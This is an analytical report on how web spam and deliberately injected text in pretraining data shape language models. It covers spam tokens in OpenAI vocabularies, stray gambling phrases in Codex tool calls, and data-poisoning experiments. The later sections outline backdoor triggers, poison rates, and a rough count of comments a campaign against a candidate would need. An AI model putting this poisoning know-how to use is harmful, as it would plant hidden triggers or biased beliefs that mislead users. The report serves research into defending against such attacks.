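| Inference between sentences | 49.26% | 50.35% | 52.31% |
| Following the given context | 40.60% | 42.41% | 46.30% |
| Summarisation (ROUGE-2 score) | 12.16 | 11.79 | 13.14 |
| Common sense and world knowledge | 64.38% | 64.77% | 64.84% |

Masking accounted for the whole improvement in perplexity, from 9.64 to 9.53. It also helped on most tasks but made summaries slightly worse. Keeping documents whole brought further gains, especially on tasks where the model had to rely on the text it was given. The improvement in perplexity was much smaller than the one Zhao and colleagues measured. Their models were about a tenth of the size and were trained on a mix of web pages, books and code, with some of the largest gains on code.

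Keeping hacked pages whole has a drawback, because the older method would sometimes have cut a page just where the closing spam began. The model would then have predicted the casino links without the article in its context, and could not have learned to link the two. Most of the web documents that Ding and colleagues used had fewer than 2,048 tokens, so an ordinary news article would usually stay together with its spam.

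A long block of spam could also do damage by taking up space. If the links above the headline fill most of a sequence, the end of the article spills into another one, where the model reads it without the beginning. This could matter most for facts that appear in few places, such as a council vote that only one newspaper reported. Ding and colleagues found that keeping documents whole improved accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 43.9% to 46.7% but made no significant difference on an easier set. They suggest that the hard questions depend more on rare facts, which a model can't learn elsewhere if one document is damaged.

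### Why masking doesn't separate spam from the article

Several recent models use masking. Developers adopted it for *KORMo* (2025), a Korean and English model, after average benchmark performance rose from 43.38% to 44.48% in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the same kind of mask. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) calls masks at document boundaries typical, but that model's developers let documents in different languages attend to each other so that the model could transfer what it learned in English to Korean. With this design, the model could use an unrelated English page, including any spam on it, as context for a Korean political article.

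*Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) notes that much about how packing affects models is still unclear. It describes experiments that switch attention between documents on and off.

Masking doesn't separate the report from spam on the same library page, because the software tells documents apart by a number and gives the whole page the same one. To separate them, the software would need the points where the report begins and ends, which the HTML of a hacked page seldom marks reliably.

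The Beam model's developers leave the first token of each new document out of the loss. With masking, the model has no earlier text to predict that token from. The first casino word after the library report is almost as unpredictable, but the software doesn't detect a boundary there, so the model trains on this token, the one that can link the article to the spam.

Masking might still help indirectly. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the marker between two unrelated documents with a line break, models trained with masking put less attention weight on the first document than the other models did. Often only a line break separates spam from an article, so a model trained mostly on properly separated documents may be better at ignoring casino links above a headline. However, the test measured attention in finished models and didn't examine what a model learns from such a page.

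### Random noise in training data

There seems to be no controlled experiment that inserts irrelevant text into articles and trains a model on the result. In the closest experiment, from *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), Ru, Xie and colleagues added random tokens to about 8 billion tokens of web text and trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture. They tested noise levels of 1%, 5% and 20%.

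Training with 5% noise raised the loss on clean text by about 0.2%, and training with 20% noise raised it by only about 1%. On text from Wikipedia and scientific papers, the models trained with noise did slightly better than the model trained without it. The researchers also used a simple classifier to sort texts by sentiment or topic based on the models' internal features. Its average accuracy was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

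These results suggest that a model can keep meaningless text separate from the rest of what it learns. Ru and colleagues' explanation assumes that clean text and noise never start with the same text. If a passage starts with gibberish, the model can predict more gibberish without changing what it predicts after normal sentences.

On a hacked page, the assumption fails where it matters most, at the first spam link. The first casino link under the library report follows several paragraphs of normal text. A clean copy of the report begins with the same paragraphs, so the model can't use them to distinguish the two versions. The experiment doesn't test this situation. Ru and colleagues describe their data as clean text and noise joined together, and they don't say that the noise interrupted individual articles.

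Casino spam also differs from random tokens because it repeats a small vocabulary. In one test closer to this, Ru and colleagues used 5% noise and drew most of it from about 2,000 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens. The model learned this noise more easily than fully random noise, and its loss on clean text was lower. But accuracy with the simple classifier fell to 69.8%. The drop disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier, so the damage seems limited. Still, a developer who checks only the loss could miss an effect of repetitive spam.

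### Whether words that appear together become facts

A model might also pick up a false belief from words that keep appearing together. If one councillor's name appears in fifty hacked articles, each with casino links, the model could learn that the name and the casino words tend to occur on the same page. It could learn this without treating it as a fact about the councillor.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, used invented facts to study the difference between learning that words occur together and learning a fact. They trained existing models further on sentences such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", with ten different wordings for each fact. Other sentences said which animal each city was famous for. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answered every simple question about these facts correctly.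 It answered only 38.8% of questions correctly when they required combining two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for.

The researchers also found that the model gave "Copperton" almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not". The model had learned that the names belong together but had mostly not learned how they are related.

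The model did much better after training on texts that gave the same facts indirectly, answering 92.5% of the two-step questions correctly. One such text might assign a colour to each of three cities and then say that Andoria's capital is the green one. All three cities appear equally often, so counting which words occur together doesn't reveal the capital.

These sentences stated facts and casino links don't, so applying the result to spam takes some inference. If a model can fail to learn the relationship in a plain sentence after ten wordings, it seems unlikely to learn one between a councillor and a block of links several paragraphs away. At most, casino words would become slightly more likely after the councillor's name. Researchers could check this with the same negation test. If the probability of "casino" rose equally after "The councillor supports the" and "The councillor does not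 support the", the model would have learned an association between words, not a political position.

Such associations may also fade as training continues. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) examines how models connect words in speech to children with tokens that describe the surroundings. Early in training, the connections followed how often a word and its matching token appeared within the same 512 tokens, a span that could easily include both an article and its spam. Later improvements depended less on these counts. The study concerns word meaning, so it offers only loose support for a similar pattern with names and spam.

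A model can learn a wrong answer from words that often appear together, even if its training data never states that answer. Zhang, Li and Wu cite earlier research in which models named Toronto as the capital of Canada because Toronto appears with Canada so often in their training data. The same mistake is much less likely with most spam. Toronto is a plausible answer to a question about capitals, but someone asking who chairs the town council wouldn't expect the name of a casino brand.

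The risk is greater when the spam fits the subject. The *Spacing* article on drug policy, for instance, carried advertisements for rehab centres, which could plausibly come up in an answer about treatment. If many articles on drug policy linked to the same company, a model might start to mention it when someone asks where to get help. Spam stuffed with election keywords could likewise put one candidate's name next to many unrelated stories. Injected text that openly favours one side is a more direct risk, and Graf and colleagues found that small amounts of it can change a model's preferences.

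## What traces has web spam left in released models?

The clearest trace is in the vocabulary of OpenAI's models. About 41% of the long Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary are phrases from pornography or gambling sites, and OpenAI used the same vocabulary in later models, including GPT-5. The models often fail to repeat or explain these phrases. In 2026, users reported that OpenAI's models were inserting Chinese gambling phrases into unrelated work. This evidence concerns web spam in general, because a vocabulary doesn't record whether a phrase came from a hacked newspaper or a casino's own website.

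### How a spam phrase becomes a token

Before training a model, developers build its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pairs in a sample of text. With the five-character Chinese advertising phrase for "win the lottery every day", the software might first join the bytes of each character, then the two characters for "lottery", and eventually the whole phrase. The merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a fixed size, about 200,000 tokens for GPT-4o, so a phrase that gets in must have been common in the sample.

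This is easy to see in Chinese because Chinese has no spaces between words. The software usually splits text at spaces first and merges only within the pieces, so the English words "win the lottery every day" would not become a single token. English spam could be just as common without leaving such an obvious trace, since a vocabulary might well contain "casino" even if the sample had no spam.

*Problematic Tokens* (2024) lists a GPT-4o token that means "WeChat official account win the lottery every day". Another token, the name of a lottery game called Beijing Racing, is number 13,492 in the vocabulary, so the software added it early. According to the paper, such terms are uncommon in Chinese as a whole, which suggests that the sample of text was unrepresentative.

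Merging counts every occurrence of a phrase, including repeats on the same page. The gambling phrase that appears 67 times on the Chinese news page in mC4 would count as much as a phrase that appears once on each of 67 pages. Spammers who stuff pages with keywords therefore have a large influence on the vocabulary.

### Counting the spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Many spam phrases look harmless, such as "green grass", which refers to a well-known piece of pornographic software. To label GPT-4o's Chinese tokens, Zhang and colleagues assembled twelve native speakers, including six experts with doctorates in fields such as Chinese linguistics and sociology. When the labellers were unsure about a token, they searched Google for the exact phrase. If at least three of the first five results were pornography or gambling, they labelled the token accordingly. A search for Donald Trump's Chinese name,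 which is also a token, returned only ordinary news sites.

Among tokens of more than two characters, the team found 219 from pornography and 459 from gambling, together 40.9% of such tokens. Including unofficial game servers, video phrases and odd fragments brings the number of polluted tokens to 773, or 46.6%.

The paper's abstract gives a much lower share for pornography and gambling, more than 23%, which doesn't match the results table. That figure probably comes from a count in the appendix that also includes two-character tokens, where 23.3% of 3,920 tokens were polluted in any category. The right figure for long tokens is therefore about 41%, although the paper's totals don't fully agree. The percentages imply about 1,660 long tokens, but a screenshot of the labelling tool shows 923, and the smaller total would make the share even higher.

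For other companies' vocabularies, the researchers trained a language model to do the labelling:

| Vocabulary | Pornography | Gambling | Other | Total | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later | 219 | 459 | 95 | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 8 | 0 | 110 | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 1 | 13 | 34 | 48 | 1.00% |
| GLM4 | 4 | 2 | 13 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 17 | 0.17% |
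| Llama 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5.77% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The figures for the other companies are probably too high. In DeepSeek's vocabulary, the labelling model counted "sexual disease" as adult content, and in GLM4's it counted a recipe fragment about heating vegetable oil as an anomaly. Llama 3's share looks large only because its vocabulary has so few long Chinese tokens, about 100.

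A low count doesn't prove that the training data was clean. A vocabulary with few long Chinese tokens can't contain many spam phrases, which may help explain the zero for GPT-4. Developers can also choose the text used to build the vocabulary separately from the training data. DeepSeek built its vocabulary from 24 gigabytes of text, a tiny amount compared with a modern training corpus.

One of GPT-4o's tokens is the name of a Japanese pornographic actress. Zhang and colleagues estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the model's Chinese training data. To check this, they mixed such pages into an open corpus in that proportion and built a new vocabulary from it. Her name became token number 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, 185,946. This makes the estimate plausible for the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary, provided that text resembled the open corpus.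 The test can't show whether OpenAI removed those pages before training the model.

The researchers' claim that her name appears about 2.6 times as often as a Chinese word for "hello" seems to be a mistake. The two tokens have almost the same token number, so by the researchers' formula they should be about equally frequent. The calculation multiplies each frequency by the token's length, and the name has five characters while "hello" has two, so the name would take up about two and a half times as much text without appearing much more often. It is still surprising that the two are about equally common.

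### Repeating and explaining the phrases

The spam tokens cause measurable problems. Zhang and colleagues asked several GPT models to explain ordinary and polluted tokens, and had DeepSeek-V3 judge the explanations. They also asked the models to repeat each token exactly. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

| Model | Explain ordinary | Explain polluted | Repeat ordinary | Repeat polluted |
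|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| o3-mini | 89.0% | 30.7% | 89.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 81.8% | 47.9% | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |

GPT-4-turbo, which has the older vocabulary without the spam tokens, repeated all of the same phrases correctly. It processes each phrase as a series of shorter tokens that also appear in ordinary text. GPT-4o receives each phrase as a single number, without the characters that make it up. If that number was rare in training, the model has had little chance to learn what it stands for.

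The phrases may also be slightly harder in themselves, since GPT-4-turbo was 14 points less accurate at explaining them than at explaining ordinary tokens. The gap for GPT-4o was 44 points, so its vocabulary probably accounts for most of its difficulty.

### The embeddings in gpt-oss

Researchers can examine the spam tokens more directly in gpt-oss, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) OpenAI has published. Its vocabulary extends GPT-4o's, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, a technical description of the model. In *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* (2025), Lennart Finke looked at the embedding of each token, which is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. He calculated the length of each embedding:

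length = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

Here e₁ to eₙ are the numbers in the list. Many training methods use weight decay, which shrinks a model's numbers slightly at every step. If a token never appears in training, little counteracts the shrinking, so its embedding should end up short.

Finke found a group of tokens with short embeddings, but several Chinese spam phrases had unusually long ones, as did some words in Abkhaz, Armenian and Thai. One lottery phrase had a length of 207.7, compared with 233.2 for the English word "The". This is hard to explain if the model never saw the spam phrases. A commenter on the article objected that many factors affect the length of an embedding, and that the argument depends on details of the training method that OpenAI may not have disclosed. Researchers would have to change these factors one at a time to establish the cause.

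Finke's second test avoids this problem. He took the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked five OpenAI models to translate each one and name its language, four times per model. GPT-5 answered correctly all four times for 18 of the 49 phrases in his results and never answered correctly for another 19. Anthropic's Claude 4 always answered correctly, so the phrases can be translated.

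A token's number contains no information about its characters, so a model that translates the token reliably must have learned about it in training. Finke concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on some phrases from pornographic websites. The failures are harder to interpret, because a model might have seen a token a few times without learning its meaning. The small number of attempts also makes individual results uncertain. For example, one phrase is in the table twice, and GPT-5 translated it correctly at least twice in one row and never in the other.

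Even a correct translation doesn't show that the model was trained on spam pages. Models tended to recognise phrases that had more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code (rank correlation 0.448). Some GitHub projects contain spam, but others contain lists of banned words for content moderation, and a model could have learned a casino's name from one of those lists.

Finke nevertheless thinks the results show room for better filtering of pretraining data, since developers would presumably not want these phrases.

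### Gambling phrases in Codex and ChatGPT

In early 2026, users began to see such phrases without asking for them. In the OpenAI developer forum post *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported finding them in Codex's messages and in a file it had edited. They seemed to appear around tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to have other software do something, such as change a file.

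Another user in that discussion posted a log from 20 February 2026. In it, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a sensible test plan in Japanese, then added a garbled tool call containing a lottery phrase. The user saw Chinese text only when the model was working with a long context. An earlier version produced none on the same task.

In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a developer describes a worse failure with GPT-5.2's chat model. Instead of making a tool call, it listed gambling sites and then repeated the name of the tool until the developer restarted the server. Web search was not involved, so the model hadn't copied the text from a page it was reading. The developer couldn't reproduce the problem after removing two settings that restricted tool calls.

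Users of GPT-5.4 reported similar problems. In *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, one user said that lottery phrases appeared in a tool call that should have updated insurance details, and that the update never ran. In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, a user found a lottery phrase after an otherwise normal report from a scheduled task. Someone replied that Google's Gemini and other models produce similar stray text, but gave no examples.

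These reports show that the fault occurs, but not how often, because people post about failures and not about tool calls that work. OpenAI's support staff asked for the IDs of affected requests but gave no cause in these discussions. The company doesn't appear to have published an explanation elsewhere.

In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a training reward that favoured such words. Models can therefore pick up strange wording after pretraining, so the gambling phrases may not come from web pages alone.

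The output suggests a connection with the vocabulary. *Is ChatGPT hacked?* includes two phrases from Finke's table, "Dongchen" and "platform general agent". In the Codex discussion, lottery phrases appear next to a Thai expression about an oath of allegiance, and Finke lists a token for that oath among those with long embeddings. The output looks more like a series of odd tokens from several languages than a remembered web page.

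### Did the models learn the spam or hardly see it?

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the phrases were common in pretraining but missing from later training. A model would then have learned which spam phrases appear together, as they do on the Chinese news page, but not how to explain them or use them properly.

The rival explanation is that OpenAI built the vocabulary from raw web text, then removed most of the spam before training the model. The spam phrases would still have tokens, but the model would rarely have seen them, making them what researchers call undertrained tokens. *Problematic Tokens* supports this view, attributing the trouble to a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. A commenter in *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* also supports it, and suspects that OpenAI was simply careless. The commenter argues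 that if GPT-4o had been trained on so much Chinese spam, researchers who extract memorised text from OpenAI's models would have found more of it.

The test results suggest that some polluted tokens were much more common in GPT-4o's training data than others. The model explained 44% of them and repeated 54%, which it could hardly have done without seeing some of them in training. But a model trained on a phrase thousands of times should be able to copy it easily, so GPT-4o's failure to repeat nearly half suggests that many were rare. OpenAI may well have removed much, but not all, of the spam after building the vocabulary. The long embeddings in gpt-oss don't fully fit this explanation, and nobody outside the company can check it without the training data.

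The two explanations also differ on why GPT models respond to one spam phrase with another. The models may have learned that the phrases appear together, or they may confuse tokens they were barely trained on because those tokens have similar embeddings. Finke found that the unusual tokens' embeddings were more alike than average. Both causes could contribute, so this behaviour is weaker evidence of learned associations than it first appears.

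This uncertainty matters for pages like the library report. If OpenAI filtered out the spam by removing whole pages, GPT-4o may never have been trained on many of the articles that carried it. If the spam stayed in, the model was trained on the articles and the spam together. The vocabulary looks the same in either case, so it can't be used to tell which happened.

### Could separate spam tokens protect the article?

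Playing devil's advocate, the commenter in *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* also suggests that a model might learn to ignore spam tokens and attend to neighbouring text. It could then learn from the genuine article on a spam-filled page without the spam distorting what it learns about other words.

This makes some sense because, when a lottery phrase has its own token, many of the adjustments it causes affect an embedding that ordinary text never uses. Without that token, the tokenizer would split the phrase into tokens such as "day" and "win", which also appear in news reports. A single token also takes up less of the training sequence than five or ten.

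But the protection would be incomplete, because all tokens share the rest of the model's weights. It would also do little against English casino links, which use ordinary words such as "slot" and "bonus". If spam tokens cause the failed tool calls, they aren't harmless. Nobody seems to have tested the idea, and the commenter doesn't believe OpenAI planned it.

### Political phrases in the same vocabulary

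GPT-4o's vocabulary also contains political phrases, including Donald Trump's name and "Socialism with Chinese characteristics", a Communist Party slogan. Finke found a token for the name of a Chinese website for nationalists and military enthusiasts, and was surprised that such political content was common enough to get one. All five OpenAI models in his test recognised the site's name every time.

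The models learned what the website's name refers to, but this doesn't show that they adopted the site's views. A website's name can become frequent simply because it is in the header of every page. The name is also not injected spam, so it isn't evidence of how casino links around a political article affect what models learn.

The most likely connection between the Thai oath phrase and the gambling phrase in the Codex log is that both have unusual tokens. The log contains no claim about the oath, so the phrase is weak evidence of a link between politics and gambling. None of these tests included questions about a party, a politician or a policy. The evidence links spam phrases to one another and to failed tool calls, but it does not show that they change what a model says about politics.

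## How much injected text does it take to change what a model says?

A very small amount of injected text can change what a model says if someone writes it for that purpose. In one experiment, 250 planted documents made models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a secret phrase. In another, planted comments that made up one token in 100,000 and praised one company over its rival shifted a small model's preferences. Casino links should affect political answers much less, because they contain no political claims and nobody wrote them to influence a model.

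Both experiments are examples of data poisoning, which means placing text in training data to change a model's behaviour. They give a rough upper bound on the effect of ordinary spam, because casino advertising should change a model's opinions less than the same amount of text designed to change them. They can't show how large the effect of the advertising is.

### Poisoning one token in a thousand

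*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether poisoned text in pretraining still affects a model after it has been trained as an assistant. (This is not the team that found spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary.) The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Of these, 100 million tokens (0.1%) were poisoned text that looked like chats between a user and an assistant. They then gave the models the usual further training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

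Three of the four attacks were backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular string of text, the trigger, appears in the prompt. One made models answer with gibberish, in some cases for every prompt that contained the trigger. Another made them repeat their prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. Both survived the further training, but the third, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not.

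The remaining attack is closer to political influence because it has no trigger and affects anyone who asks about the subject. The planted chats always favoured one side of a comparison, such as HP printers over Epson printers, or answered a factual comparison wrongly. For each comparison, the researchers used 40 questions for training and kept 10 for testing. The poisoned models favoured the planted answers more than clean models did, even after the further training. When the researchers asked the largest model whether Texas is bigger than California, it answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states.

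The paper's abstract also mentions a rate of 0.001%, a hundred times lower. That rate applies only to the gibberish attack, because the researchers didn't test the other attacks at lower rates. Their results therefore don't show whether so little text could change a belief.

### 250 documents and a secret phrase

Researchers had usually described poison as a share of the training data. If an attack needs a fixed share, such as 0.1%, larger models should be harder to attack, because they train on more text and the attacker has to inject more of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share or only on the number of poisoned documents.

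The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with an excerpt from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

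A backdoor that made a model switch from English to German also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. It slowly weakened when the researchers continued training the model on clean text. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Planted comments about rival companies

Graf and colleagues tested injected opinions at rates as low as 0.001%. They trained models with 65 million, 150 million, 260 million, 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, to which they added short exchanges that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. In one, someone asks whether Boeing is the better manufacturer for cargo airlines, and the reply is yes, with praise for the range and reliability of its freighters.

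For each pair of companies, the researchers kept 20 exchanges for testing. The score is how often the model gave a higher probability to the reply that favoured the planted company than to the same reply with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%, and the models trained without poison scored between 51% and 57%.

The score doesn't measure what a model would write by itself. A model might give the pro-Boeing sentence a higher probability and still produce a balanced comparison when someone asks for one.

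The largest model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 52 billion tokens. If the planted exchanges were as long as the comments in the pipeline test, or roughly 50 tokens each, the poison rates correspond to these amounts:

| Poison rate | Tokens of poison | Planted exchanges | Shift in the base model | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 520,000 | about 10,000 | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
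| 0.01% | 5.2 million | about 100,000 | +18.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 52 million | about 1 million | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the base model's score rose from 52.5% to 63.7%, so its preference changed in roughly one comparison out of nine. Using a hundred times as much poison added less than eight more points. With one exchange per web page, the lowest rate would take about 10,000 pages.

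The injected text was also repetitive. Each experiment used only 40 different exchanges, so even at the lowest rate each one appeared about 260 times.

It is not clear how these amounts would grow with the size of the corpus. If the share needed stays the same, 0.001% of a corpus of 6 trillion tokens is 60 million tokens, or about 1.2 million comments. Since an injected comment has roughly a 4% chance of getting through the pipeline, somebody would have to post about 30 million. If only the number of comments matters, as with the gibberish backdoor, 10,000 in the corpus might be enough, which would take about 260,000 posted comments.

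The published results offer some support for the lower figure. At a rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 tokens of poison and shifted by 9.5 points. At a rate of 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points. The rates differ tenfold, but the amounts of poison and the shifts are similar. Other pairs of models fit less well. The 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points after 600,000 tokens of poison, and the largest model by only 11.2 after 520,000. These comparisons are only tentative evidence, because Graf and colleagues didn't design the experiment to separate the effect of the amount of poison from the effect of its rate.

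### How much remains after instruction tuning

Most people use instruction-tuned models, so the last column of the table matters more to them than the one before it. Graf and colleagues tuned the models on example conversations without any poison, which reduced the largest model's shift from 11.2 points to 2.3 at the lowest rate and from 19.0 to 2.6 at the highest. Smaller models kept more of the effect. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%.

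A shift of two or three points is hard to interpret because it is based on 60 test questions and did not get clearly larger with a hundred times as much poison. But the shift was positive for all 15 combinations of model size and poison rate, which would be surprising if it were pure chance.

Part of the fall may come from a difference in test format. The researchers tested each base model in the same format as its planted text, but tested the instruction-tuned models in a chat format. An instruction-tuned model might still have the preference but show it less when the question is in a different format from the planted text.

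The results in the table come from exchanges labelled "User" and "Assistant". Unlabelled exchanges shifted the largest base model by 18.2 points, almost as much as labelled ones. After instruction tuning, their effect on that model was −0.3 points, which is effectively zero. This is somewhat reassuring, because real comments on a news site look more like the unlabelled exchanges.

Other research is less reassuring. Zhang, Rando and colleagues still found planted preferences in assistants with up to 7 billion parameters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors generally survived later training better when the planted text stated them in ordinary prose than when it gave example dialogues. It also found that larger models retained backdoors more often, whereas Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend with size. Both results could be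 right, because a backdoor is not an opinion, but it is too early to assume that instruction tuning removes planted opinions from large models.

### How casino spam differs from poison

The amount of spam on the web is not what limits its effect. The polluted share of mC4's Chinese text, about 2%, is some 20 times the highest poison rate in these experiments. The more important difference is in what the text contains and where it appears:

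| Injected text | Does it make a claim? | Is the claim about the page's political subject? | Is it consistent? | Does a rare trigger isolate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor | No | No | Yes, gibberish always follows the trigger | Yes |
| Comments favouring Boeing | Yes | No | Yes, Boeing always wins | No |
| Casino links around a council report | Only about casinos | No | The links are, but the articles vary | No |
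| Comments attacking a candidate | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone organises them | Usually not, but an obscure name could work like one |

Training on a planted claim, such as a reply stating that Boeing is better, directly raises the probability that the model will repeat it. The links around the library report contain at most the claim that a casino offers a generous bonus.

Even spam that fits the page's subject, like the rehab adverts in *Spacing*'s article on drug policy, contains no argument about what drug law should be, so it is unlikely to change which policy a model's answers support.

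Spammers repeat themselves at least as much as the researchers did, but they put the same links next to whatever the hacked sites had published, so the repetition doesn't tie the links to any one subject.

### Why 250 documents are not enough for casino links

The 250-document result probably depends on the rarity of the trigger. Suppose that a certain cue, which could be a phrase or a subject, appears in many training documents. Injected text follows it in *s* of them and something else follows it in the other *c*. A calibrated model would then continue the cue with the injected text with this probability:

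p = s / (s + c)

A secret phrase never appears in clean documents, so *c* is zero and *p* is 1, however much clean text is added. The model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern, and 250 were enough for the gibberish backdoor.

Unlike a rare trigger, library closures are a common subject, so many clean articles also discuss them. If casino links follow 250 articles about closures and 100,000 others have no such links, *p* is about 0.25%. With a million clean articles and the same 250 hacked pages, *p* would be about 0.025%. For casino spam, the share of affected articles should therefore matter more than their number. This is an inference from how training works, since Souly and colleagues did not compare rare triggers with common subjects.

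The same reasoning may explain why planted comments about Boeing worked even though the company's name is common. Many web pages mention both Boeing and Airbus, but few say which is better for cargo airlines, so there would be little clean text to outweigh the planted answers.

Casino spam has its own rare triggers, such as lottery phrases that hardly ever appear in ordinary text. A few hundred pages containing such a phrase might well teach a model to continue it with more spam, but this would affect a political answer only if the phrase appeared in the conversation.

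### When a small campaign could matter

An organised comment campaign against a candidate would be more like the planted comments about Boeing than like casino spam. The comments would make a claim, appear on pages about the candidate, and possibly use similar wording each time. They would also contain none of the words that trigger spam filters.

Such a campaign would probably work best against somebody obscure. If 50 documents in a corpus discuss a candidate for the town council, and 200 injected comments call her corrupt, four fifths of the texts about her would contain the accusation, counting each comment as one text. For a head of government who appears in a million documents, the same 200 comments would make up about 0.02%. Even for the council candidate, 200 comments might be too few for the model to learn anything from them, since Graf and colleagues' lowest setting used about 50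 times as many.

A well-known name can also act as a trigger, at least during instruction tuning. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which about 100 poisoned instruction-tuning examples made a model fail on inputs containing "Joe Biden". Instruction-tuning data is far smaller than a pretraining corpus, so there are fewer clean examples to offset the poisoned ones, and people who post comments on news sites usually can't add to it.

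The links promoting the United Arab Emirates' ambassador on Jeff Connaughton's hacked website are a borderline case. They concern a political figure, but a link usually has too few words to make an argument. If someone placed the same flattering sentence about the ambassador on thousands of sites, that would be much closer to the experiment with rival companies.

### Chinese state media and answers about politics

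None of these pretraining experiments tested a model's political views. The nearest evidence is in *State media control influences large language models*, where Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied news that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and almost 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

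They first searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training corpus built partly from mC4. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long sequences of words with the state's articles. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share was 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, which means much of the text had spread to other sites.

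According to the paper, there are 41 times as many of these documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison counts copies of the state's articles on any website but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers also searched for copies of Wikipedia text on other websites, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

The matching method allows for adverts and other material around an article, so some of the matching documents may also contain injected spam. The study doesn't include a count of these documents.

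To test whether state media can change a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news about similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. Each version received up to 64,000 documents and then the same instruction tuning in English. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with that of a version without the extra documents and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

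After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new version of the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so, so some of the effect seems to come from training on Chinese text in general.

One question, asked in Chinese, was whether China is an autocracy. The version trained without extra documents answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. The version trained on other state-controlled news also denied that China is an autocracy but described its political system as a hybrid. Injected political text might have this kind of framing effect.

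The effect persisted after instruction tuning, whereas most of the preference for Boeing and the other planted favourites disappeared. The two experiments are hard to compare because Graf and colleagues mixed small amounts of poisoned text into the whole of pretraining, while Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the state's articles alone, at the end of pretraining. Waight and colleagues warn that later text probably influences a model more. Their 6,400 articles therefore don't show how many it would take if the articles were scattered among billions of other documents.

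The researchers also looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models. Given the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word. In a blind comparison of GPT-3.5's answers about China, nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%.

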